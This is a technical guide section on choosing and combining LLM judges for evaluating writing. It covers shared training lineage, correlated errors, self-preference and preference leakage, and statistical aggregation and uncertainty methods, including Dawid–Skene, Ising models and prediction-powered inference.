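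## Choosing judges with different training histories

Kohli and *SynthAVE* both found that judges from the same family usually share more errors than judges from different families, but a panel from five companies can still contain closely related models. To find them, an evaluator has to look at each judge's training lineage, which is everything it inherits from earlier models and data.

### What judges can inherit

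| What two judges may share | Why it could make them agree | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Both start with the same knowledge and habits | Developers usually name the base of an open-weight model, but seldom that of a closed one |
| Text from the web | Both learned from the same books, forums and reviews | Little, because most developers describe it only in general terms |
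| Other models' outputs | A model picks up the style of the model that wrote its training examples | Some open projects disclose this; for closed models there are mostly allegations |
| Preference data | Both learned the tastes of the same raters | Public collections such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are open to inspection, private ones are not |
| Makers' style guides | Similar instructions to raters reward similar answers | Some developers publish their general principles, but rarely the detailed instructions |

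The training history of the Decider, a judge from the search company Perplexity, is unusually well documented. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model. Of its 626,033 training examples, 530,103 come from a public collection called tasksource. Its training code also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label synthetic examples, though Perplexity doesn't say how many of these there are. A panel made up of the Decider, a Qwen model and a GPT model would therefore have overlapping training histories, even though each judge has a different brand.

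We know this only because Perplexity released the weights, the code and a list of the data. The makers of Jev, a rival product, don't disclose their training data, and neither do the makers of the commercial LLM judges in the same study. OpenAI (in January 2025) and Anthropic (in February 2026) accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. Evaluators can't verify these accusations, but they are a reason to check a DeepSeek judge's scores against those of GPT and Claude judges before treating it as unrelated to them.

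### Models that give the same wrong answers

Shared mistakes can reveal an undisclosed relationship between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60 per cent on HELM, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

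They then used a regression to estimate what makes two models agree more often.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for an average pair from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds up three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two. On HELM, accuracy made about six times as much difference as sharing a developer. This counts against the common plan of choosing the best model from each of several companies, because those models tend to be the most alike. Part of the effect may be harmless, since if the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will agree on the correct option and be marked wrong together.

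Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Those were about 22 per cent of all the questions, and the two models differed on only about four of some 3,100. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Two Llama models with a documented link, a text model and a version that also reads images, agreed on 97 per cent. A common origin seems the most likely explanation for the match between text-unicorn and Palmyra, and an evaluator who went by company names would have counted them as two independent judges.

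The third dataset is closer to judging prose. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each score. Between models from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher between models from the same company, which could be due to chance. The 0.65 is probably an overestimate, because any noise in the human rating affects both models' differences. Still, the result doesn't show that choosing judges from different companies is enough to avoid shared errors.

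### Similar models get higher scores

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of how similar two models are. It corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. A model that is 51 per cent sure of an option therefore counts differently from one that is 99 per cent sure. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂ on questions with m options, it is

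p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1).

Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a plain correlation of hits and misses.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. On average, the scores a judge gave had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since a model that resembles a good judge is probably a good model. Each judge's correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 when the models' true accuracy was held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct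 and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

CAPA requires questions with a fixed list of options, so evaluators can't calculate it from stories. They could calculate it from a public benchmark instead, but two models that get the same physics questions wrong won't necessarily judge prose similarly.

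Agreement on written work is a more direct guide. In *ScholarPeer*, the two Gemini judges' scores for reviews of scientific papers correlated at 0.81 with each other and at 0.62 to 0.66 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores. If all three judges are equally accurate, the panel validity formula implies that adding the second Gemini model to the first would raise validity by 5 per cent, while adding Claude instead would raise it by 10 or 11 per cent. These figures come from only one same-family pair, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other families.

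### Judges that score their own relatives

A judge can also come from the same model family as one of the writers. If a Qwen model judges texts from four families and ranks Qwen's first, it may be favouring its own family, or Qwen may have written the best texts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using 9,312 judgments of chatbot replies. A judge from each of four families compared replies from every pair of families in both orders, and no judge scored its own replies.

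| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's support for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

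Support is the share of comparisons that a family won, with ties counting as half. The fourth column, which uses unrounded figures, compares how different judges rated the same writer, and it shows that all four judges favoured their own family. The last column is a more obvious measure of favouritism, but it mostly reflects the quality of the replies. Qwen looks heavily biased there mostly because its replies were the strongest, and Yi looks impartial mostly because its replies were the weakest.

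The average advantage of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, so it would matter on a leaderboard. The advantage didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for two human annotators' verdicts on a subset of the pairs, although those annotators agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time.

Familiarity explains part of this bias. Text from related models was about twice as predictable to the judges per token (a word or part of a word), and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61 per cent. Hiding the author's name therefore can't remove the bias, because a judge can still score familiar prose higher.

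Favouritism is not universal, however, and its size depends on the task:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when they ranked on overall quality without a rubric.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the fair comparison on feedback about stories. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own family than the others were.
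- In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), two Llama judges gave their relatives too much credit for computer code and too little for medical conversations.

A judge can also be right to prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly where the judge was bad at the task.

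A model that answers a question badly is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by mistake, which can look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6 per cent chance of winning, only 4.9 points more than it gave the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 43.5 per cent and 22.9 points. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked remained statistically significant. The abstract and introduction define the headline figure of 89.6 per cent differently, so the individual results are safer to use.

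To run this test on stories, someone must first decide which text is worse. On AlpacaEval, three other language models decided by majority vote, so a bias shared by all the models would have gone unnoticed. An evaluator of fiction should instead use readers' ratings and compare stories that readers rated equally.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a writer from a different family if the writer learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created such writers on purpose:

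1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They chose a version with no earlier instruction training, so that it wouldn't already have learned from other models' answers.
3. The three trained copies, or students, answered the questions in two public benchmarks, and the three original models judged the students in pairs.

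The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students, one taught by each judge. For each student, it measures how far the win rate given by the student's own teacher is above the average of both judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If two equally good students each won 60 per cent of the time with their own teacher as judge and 40 per cent with the other teacher, the score would be (60 − 50)/50 = 20 per cent.

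The score was 23.6 per cent for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for those of Llama and Gemini, and almost exactly zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The near-zero score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial. Two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, since neither would favour its own student more than the other judge did.

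The next experiment varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a student of the judge (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| The data came from a student of the judge (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
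| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second and third rows matter most for choosing judges. The writer there was a student of the judge's student, so none of its training examples in this experiment came directly from the judge, yet the bias hardly fell. The bias was much smaller with an older model from the same company than with a model two training steps away from the judge. A rule that only excludes judges of the same brand as the writer would therefore miss the larger source of bias.

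The bias grew with the share of the teacher's examples in the training data, and no share was small enough to avoid it. It was much weaker, at 5.2 per cent, when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing.

The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82 per cent of the time, so the students' texts did contain traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5 per cent to about 9 or 10. That remedy is no use for fiction, where style is part of what the judge should score. Li and colleagues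 had the most success with calibration against held-out human labels, which lowered a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Describing the problem in the judge's prompt did not help.

### Judges that don't write

An evaluator might try to avoid shared errors by using a different kind of judge. Jev and the Decider are "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, without writing text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 ratings from nine datasets with human labels. The decision models were often about as accurate as the LLM judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much.

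The decision models differed from the LLM judges much less in their errors than in their design. The researchers took each decision model's twelve most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 per model, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. On Jev's errors, 96.0 per cent of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were unrelated. On the Decider's errors, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Some of these are probably not real errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed.

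ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, is the dataset closest to the subject here.

| Grader | Gave the same level as the human label |
|---|---|
| Jev | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider | 47.1% |
| Held-out human rater, compared with the other raters | 51.4% |

Jev and the LLM judges were all too strict. In the human labels, 36 per cent of the ratings were in the top two levels, but none of these four judges put more than about 4 per cent there. This strictness explains most of the errors they shared on the essays, and it would do little harm if the evaluator only wanted to rank the essays. Strict judges also look worse because nearly half of the human labels are averages that fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up.

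The Decider is a partial exception, and nobody has yet explained why. It scored the essays far more like the human raters, but on its twelve most confident errors, all three LLM judges were also wrong in the same direction. With a decision model added to the three LLM judges, the panel's median score was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge's score.

These results suggest that a judge's training matters more than the form of its output. A judge that learned from human readers, like the reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes, is a better candidate for adding variety to the panel. It might still share a base model with the other judges, so it needs the same checks as any other candidate.

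### Do all models write alike?

Choosing judges from different model families would achieve little if the leading models had all learned nearly the same taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that the models' writing has converged in this way. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. To compare two responses, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

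The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some models used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a phone case. When the models wrote metaphors about time, their responses appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the responses are concentrated but dispute how unusual this is. The original study compared them with responses to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. Any two people's answers to the same question would easily exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their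 median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remained.

The two clusters also disappeared in responses from 43 of the original study's models, where 90 per cent used the river, only 3 per cent used anything to do with weaving, and the rest were scattered over many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that the critics tried. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human responses, and people have been comparing time to a river since antiquity. The critics conclude only that the published evidence had not established the hivemind, not that it is a myth.

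*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Responses by different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for responses by different people. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. This is the best evidence so far that models converge more than people do, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about three human answers per prompt and the models' answers were four times as long. The researchers checked that length didn't explain the similarity between repeated answers from one model, but they didn't report that check for answers from different models. The 23 models were also all open-weight, and many were small.

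None of these studies shows that models that write alike also judge alike. Jiang and colleagues did test judges, using 25 human ratings per response, and found that the judges' scores correlated less with human ratings when responses were similar in quality or divided the raters. But narrowing the range of quality lowers even a good judge's correlation, so the drop isn't evidence of a special weakness.

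If judges favour text they find predictable, and models write more like each other than like people, then every LLM judge may be somewhat biased towards every LLM writer. The study by Tutone and colleagues is consistent with this, since its Llama judge scored AI stories above human ones although none of the AI writers was a Llama model. Excluding judges from the writer's model family would remove the bias specific to that family, but not the bias common to all models. An evaluator who compares human stories with AI stories should therefore not expect any choice of LLM judges to eliminate the bias.

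### Selecting the panel

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the most accurate judges make the best panel if their errors are independent. With correlated errors this is no longer guaranteed, and even an unlimited panel keeps making mistakes. If every judge is right with probability a, and a hidden factor common to all the judges gives their underlying scores a correlation of ρ, the panel's error rate can't fall below

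Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges that are right 70 per cent of the time with ρ = 0.5 (an error correlation of about 0.32), the limit is 23 per cent.

They recommend building a panel one judge at a time, each time adding the judge that contributes the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models. All three tasks have answer keys, but an evaluator of stories can follow the same method with readers' ratings:

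1. **Record each candidate's lineage.** Note the developer, exact version, base model, known training sets and any models whose outputs it learned from. Write "undisclosed" where that is the case, because an empty cell looks like an absence of relatives.
2. **Exclude relatives of the writers.** This includes a writer's teachers and students as well as models from the same company.
3. **Run a pilot on about 200 texts.** Every candidate should score all of them, and so should several readers from the intended audience. The texts should be as close in quality as those in the real evaluation.
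4. **Inspect the correlation matrix.** Subtract each judge's average for each prompt first, so that easy and hard prompts don't inflate the figures. If two candidates correlate at 0.9 or more, keep the one with the higher validity, or the cheaper one if they are equally good.
5. **Add judges one at a time.** Start with the most valid judge, then add whichever candidate raises the panel's validity most. Stop when the gain no longer justifies the cost.

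*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the competition, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. Keeping the judge's family out is often the hardest part, because a leaderboard that ranks every major family has no unrelated judges. One solution is to ignore each judge's scores for models from its own family. The judges must then all use the scale in the same way, because otherwise a family whose judge is lenient would lose points when that judge's scores are excluded.

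Another solution is a panel with one judge from each family in the competition. Given the advantages Awuni and colleagues measured, a family's own judge would raise its average score from a four-judge panel by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. Most of this would cancel out because every family would get a similar increase, whereas a family without a judge on the panel would get none. In their data, unbalanced panels gave a different outcome from a balanced one in 18.5 per cent of pairwise comparisons.

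The fifth step involves a trade-off between accuracy and difference. For two judges with validities v₁ and v₂ whose scores correlate at r, the panel validity formula simplifies to

(v₁ + v₂)/√(2 + 2r).

Suppose the first judge has a validity of 0.50.

| Second judge's validity | Correlation with the first judge | Validity of the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
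| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The near-copy adds almost nothing, while the weaker but more distinctive judge in the second row adds about three times as much. The judge in the third row is just as distinctive but makes the result worse. A second judge helps only if its validity is above v₁(√(2 + 2r) − 1). In this example, the threshold is 0.34 for a judge that correlates with the first at 0.40, and 0.47 for one that correlates at 0.90.

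The validity of a larger panel is the sum of the judges' validities divided by the square root of the sum of all the entries in their correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. If the evaluator adds a third judge to the pair in the second row, with a validity of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40 with each of the other two, the validities add up to 1.30 and the matrix entries to 5.4. The panel's validity would be 1.30/√5.4 = 0.56, only about 0.02 higher than the pair's.

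A pilot of 200 texts can't measure such small gains reliably. It can easily distinguish a correlation of 0.90 between judges from one of 0.40, so it will expose near-copies. But the margin of error on the improvement from 0.50 to 0.54 is about 0.07, and confirming that the improvement is real would take some 600 texts. Trying many candidates on the same texts makes the result less reliable, because the winning combination will have scored well partly by luck. The evaluator should therefore check the final panel on texts that weren't used to choose it. When two panels score about the same, the evaluator should take the cheaper one with fewer judges known to be related to the models that wrote the texts.

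## Combining scores, stating uncertainty and using human readers

After the panel scores the texts, the evaluator has to combine several scores for each text into one result with a margin of error. The formula for combining them usually matters less than which sources of error the margin accounts for and how many of the texts people have read.

### Averages, medians, votes and weights

A judge's harshness doesn't affect a panel's ranking if the judge scores every text, but a judge whose scores vary widely has more influence than one whose scores are close together. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash's average scores for the five models ranged from 7.16 to 9.88. Qwen 2.5 7B's ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02, so Qwen hardly affected the panel's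 ranking.

Standardising gives the judges equal influence. The evaluator subtracts each judge's mean from its scores and divides by its standard deviation, calculating both from the scores for single texts. Calculating them from the five model averages would be a mistake here, because it would give Qwen's differences as much weight as Gemini's, even though Qwen's are no larger than their margins of error. Standardised scores also depend on which texts are in the set, so they can't be compared with a fixed cut-off or with last year's results.

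Leaving out each judge's scores for models related to it creates gaps in the table, and a plain average of the remaining scores can be misleading. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Model | All five judges | Own judge left out | Own judge left out, adjusted for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
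| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Gemini 3 Flash drops from first to third when its own judge is excluded, mainly because that judge gave the highest average scores of the five. The adjustment uses least squares to fit the 20 remaining averages with one number for each model's quality and one for each judge's severity, and it puts Gemini back in first place.

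A median protects against one judge going wrong, but not against a bias that most of the panel shares. If five judges give a story 6, 6, 7, 7 and 2, the median is 6, while the 2 pulls the mean down to 5.6. If three judges overrate ornate prose and the scores are 8, 8, 8, 5 and 5, the median is 8, while the two lower scores bring the mean down to 6.8.

Majority votes discard information about how strongly each judge preferred a text. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with averaging the judges' graded answers on six datasets of labels and preferences. Averaging was more accurate on five, by 0.8 to 8.3 percentage points, and practically tied on the sixth.

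Weighting judges unequally is seldom worth the effort. Suppose two judges each have a validity of 0.50 and correlate at 0.90, and a third has a validity of 0.40 and correlates with each of them at 0.40. The ideal weights are the inverse of the correlation matrix multiplied by the list of validities. These weights and equal weights both give the panel a validity of 0.553. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate the ideal weights from a limited number of human ratings, and could easily end up with weights that perform worse than equal ones. Weighting by accuracy made almost no difference to Kohli's panel either. Dropping a judge that adds nothing is simpler than estimating weights.

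### The Dawid–Skene method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight judges without an answer key in 1979. For a panel choosing between two stories, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each judge votes for each story when the provisional answer is A, and when it is B.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that A is the right answer for each pair, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate.
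4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

The third step multiplies the judges' evidence together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the right answer. A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If nine such judges agree, the odds are multiplied by about 2,000, which gives a 99.95 per cent probability that they are right. With an error correlation of 0.4, the probability is about 88 per cent under the model used earlier for unanimous panels.

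The second step can also go wrong, because when judges make the same mistakes, their agreement raises the method's estimate of their accuracy. Suppose a panel has three near-identical judges that are right 60 per cent of the time and always vote together, and two independent judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time. The three always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent. It estimates the accuracy of each independent judge at 56 per cent, which is how often that judge agrees with the three. The final answers are right 60 per cent of the time, but the method treats them as nearly certain.

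Zhao, Shin and colleagues compared Dawid–Skene with the majority vote on six real datasets. Dawid–Skene was more accurate on three of them, by up to 10.5 points. But on two sets of preferences between chatbot replies, its accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the majority vote.

### Methods that model the dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, keep the repeated estimation but drop the assumption of independence. An Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, describes how often particular votes occur together. If vⱼ is 1 when judge j passes a story and 0 when it fails it, the probability of a set of votes, given the story's true label, is proportional to

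exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j passes stories with that label, and wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to pass the same ones.

If the w values are the same for good and bad stories, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. If they differ, whether the judges agree is also evidence of a story's quality. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which two of three judges tend to agree on one label and disagree on the other. As an invented illustration, suppose those two judges each pass half of all stories, and give the same verdict on 90 per cent of bad stories and 20 per cent of good ones. The third judge is right 60 per cent of the time. If the third fails a story and the other two pass it, a majority vote would call it good. But these votes have a probability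 of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for a bad story and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for a good one, so the story is probably bad.

This second version has no advantage for pairwise comparisons in random order. "A is better" and "B is better" then differ only in which text is labelled A, so the judges must agree equally often in both cases, and the weighted vote is enough.

The method needs many unlabelled yes-or-no votes. With ten judges, the full version must estimate about 110 numbers. Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on three tasks.

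| Task | Unlabelled items | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same w for both labels | Ising, different w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 2,500 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 3,000 | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 1,000 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The gains over the independent weighted vote are large, at 6 to 10 points. But the results don't include a comparison with the best single judge, the test that Kohli's panel failed, and all three tasks are closer to fact-checking than to literary judgement.

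CARE uses a table of scores, with a row for each text and a column for each judge. It needs no human ratings. For scores on a scale, it inverts the matrix of covariances between judges and splits the result into links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It then treats the strongest factor as quality and the rest as biases. A second version, for labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and compares the patterns across the groups.

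Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six scoring datasets, its error was 5 to 33 per cent lower than the plain average's. The headline figure is a 26.8 per cent reduction on UltraFeedback, where the target scores came from GPT-4. That figure compares CARE with majority voting, which does much worse than averaging on this dataset. Compared with averaging, CARE reduced the error there by 9 per cent. The version for labels and preferences beat averaging on all six of its datasets, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The version for scores did worse than averaging on three of those six datasets, so an evaluator has to choose the right version in advance.

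Neither method corrects a bias that the whole panel shares. In the earlier example of a panel with mostly shared bias, bias accounted for 0.5 of the variance in scores and quality for only 0.2, so bias would be the strongest factor. CARE's proof for scores also assumes that quality and bias affect the judges in unrelated (orthogonal) patterns. If quality raises every judge's score, an orthogonal bias must raise some judges' scores and lower others', so a taste for ornate prose that all the judges share breaks this assumption. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated texts to identify the quality factor when it is in doubt, as it usually will be for stories.

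### Two writing models, 200 prompts and five judges

Suppose models A and B each write one story for each of the same 200 prompts, and five judges score every story. Subtracting B's score from A's for each prompt and judge gives 1,000 differences, which average 0.25 points in A's favour. The evaluator wants to know how far this average could be from the average difference that readers would report over all prompts of this kind.

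| Source of variation in the score difference | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: A does better on some prompts than on others | 0.5 | 200 prompts | 0.0025 |
| Judge: some judges favour A more than others do | 0.04 | 5 judges | 0.008 |
| Bias for or against A that all the judges share | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1,000 differences | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.0415 |

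The standard error is √0.0415, or about 0.20, so the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.15 to 0.65. Because the interval includes zero, the panel's scores don't show that A is better.

An evaluator who treats the 1,000 differences as independent, however, would see A as a clear winner. The first, second and fourth variances add up to 1.54, so the standard error is √(1.54/1,000), or 0.04, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.33. This calculation misses the shared bias, because the bias moves all 1,000 differences by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged.

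Collecting more scores doesn't lower the standard error much. Doubling the judges to ten lowers it to 0.19, and doubling the prompts to 400 leaves it at 0.20 when rounded. Even with unlimited judges and prompts, it would be √0.03 = 0.17.

Between 0.04 and 0.20 there are two other defensible figures, which answer narrower questions.

| What the standard error allows for | Standard error |
|---|---|
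| Nothing but independent noise in 1,000 differences | 0.04 |
| Different prompts, with the same five judges | 0.06 |
| Different prompts and different judges of the same kind | 0.11 |
| The same, plus the bias that all such judges share | 0.20 |

Averaging the five differences for each prompt gives 200 averages, and the 0.06 is their standard deviation divided by √200. The 0.11 also uses the average of each judge's 200 differences. Its square is the variance of these five averages divided by 5, plus the square of 0.06, minus the residual variance divided by 1,000, which would otherwise be counted twice.

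*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' writing, covers the choice between these figures. It advises treating the judges as a random sample if the conclusion is about capable language models in general.

An evaluator can't estimate the 0.03 from the judges' scores. It corresponds to a typical shared bias of about 0.17 points, and the evaluator could estimate it from earlier comparisons where people rated the same models. Without such data, the evaluator can report the 0.11, state that it excludes shared bias, and calculate how large a bias would overturn the result.

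*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems, using 42 systems and about 350,000 judgements on real benchmarks. With a single judge, adding questions can't raise the reliability of the systems' scores above V_systems/(V_systems + V_systems×judges), where the last term is this variance. For MT-Bench, that ceiling was 0.80 when estimated from six current judges and 0.60 after adding three others, one of them deliberately weak. The smallest differences the benchmarks could detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, whereas the median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28.

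Pairwise comparison raised the ceiling to 0.99, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. But this ceiling measures reliability, so it does not account for any bias the judges share.

Rotating the judges saves money. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of judge calls, the best plan is to collect more texts and have only one judge score each, rotating through the panel. In the example above, each judge would score both stories for 40 prompts. The standard error would rise only from 0.204 to 0.213, for a fifth of the judging cost. The whole panel should still score some of the stories, because the evaluator can't otherwise measure agreement between judges.

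### Correcting the panel with human ratings

With human ratings, one can estimate the bias in the judges' scores and subtract it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes an estimate from a few human labels as imprecise, and one from many judge scores as biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two.

Suppose readers rate both stories for 50 of the 200 prompts, chosen at random.

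| | Panel: A's lead | Readers: A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts with readers | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 150 prompts without readers | 0.26 | |

On the 50 prompts, the panel overstated A's lead by 0.20. Subtracting this from the panel's estimate for the other 150 gives 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06. The correction covers every consistent difference between the panel and the readers, whether it comes from all five judges or only one, and doesn't require knowing the cause.

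The corrected figure has its own sampling error. Suppose A's lead has a variance of 1.0 between prompts according to the readers and 0.7 according to the panel, and the two measures correlate at 0.60. The standard error is then 0.136, only slightly below the 0.141 from the readers' 50 prompts alone. A refinement called PPI++ takes a weighted average of the corrected figure and the readers' own figure. The best weight for the corrected figure here is 0.54, which gives an estimate of 0.04, so most of A's apparent lead has disappeared. The standard error is 0.12, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.28.

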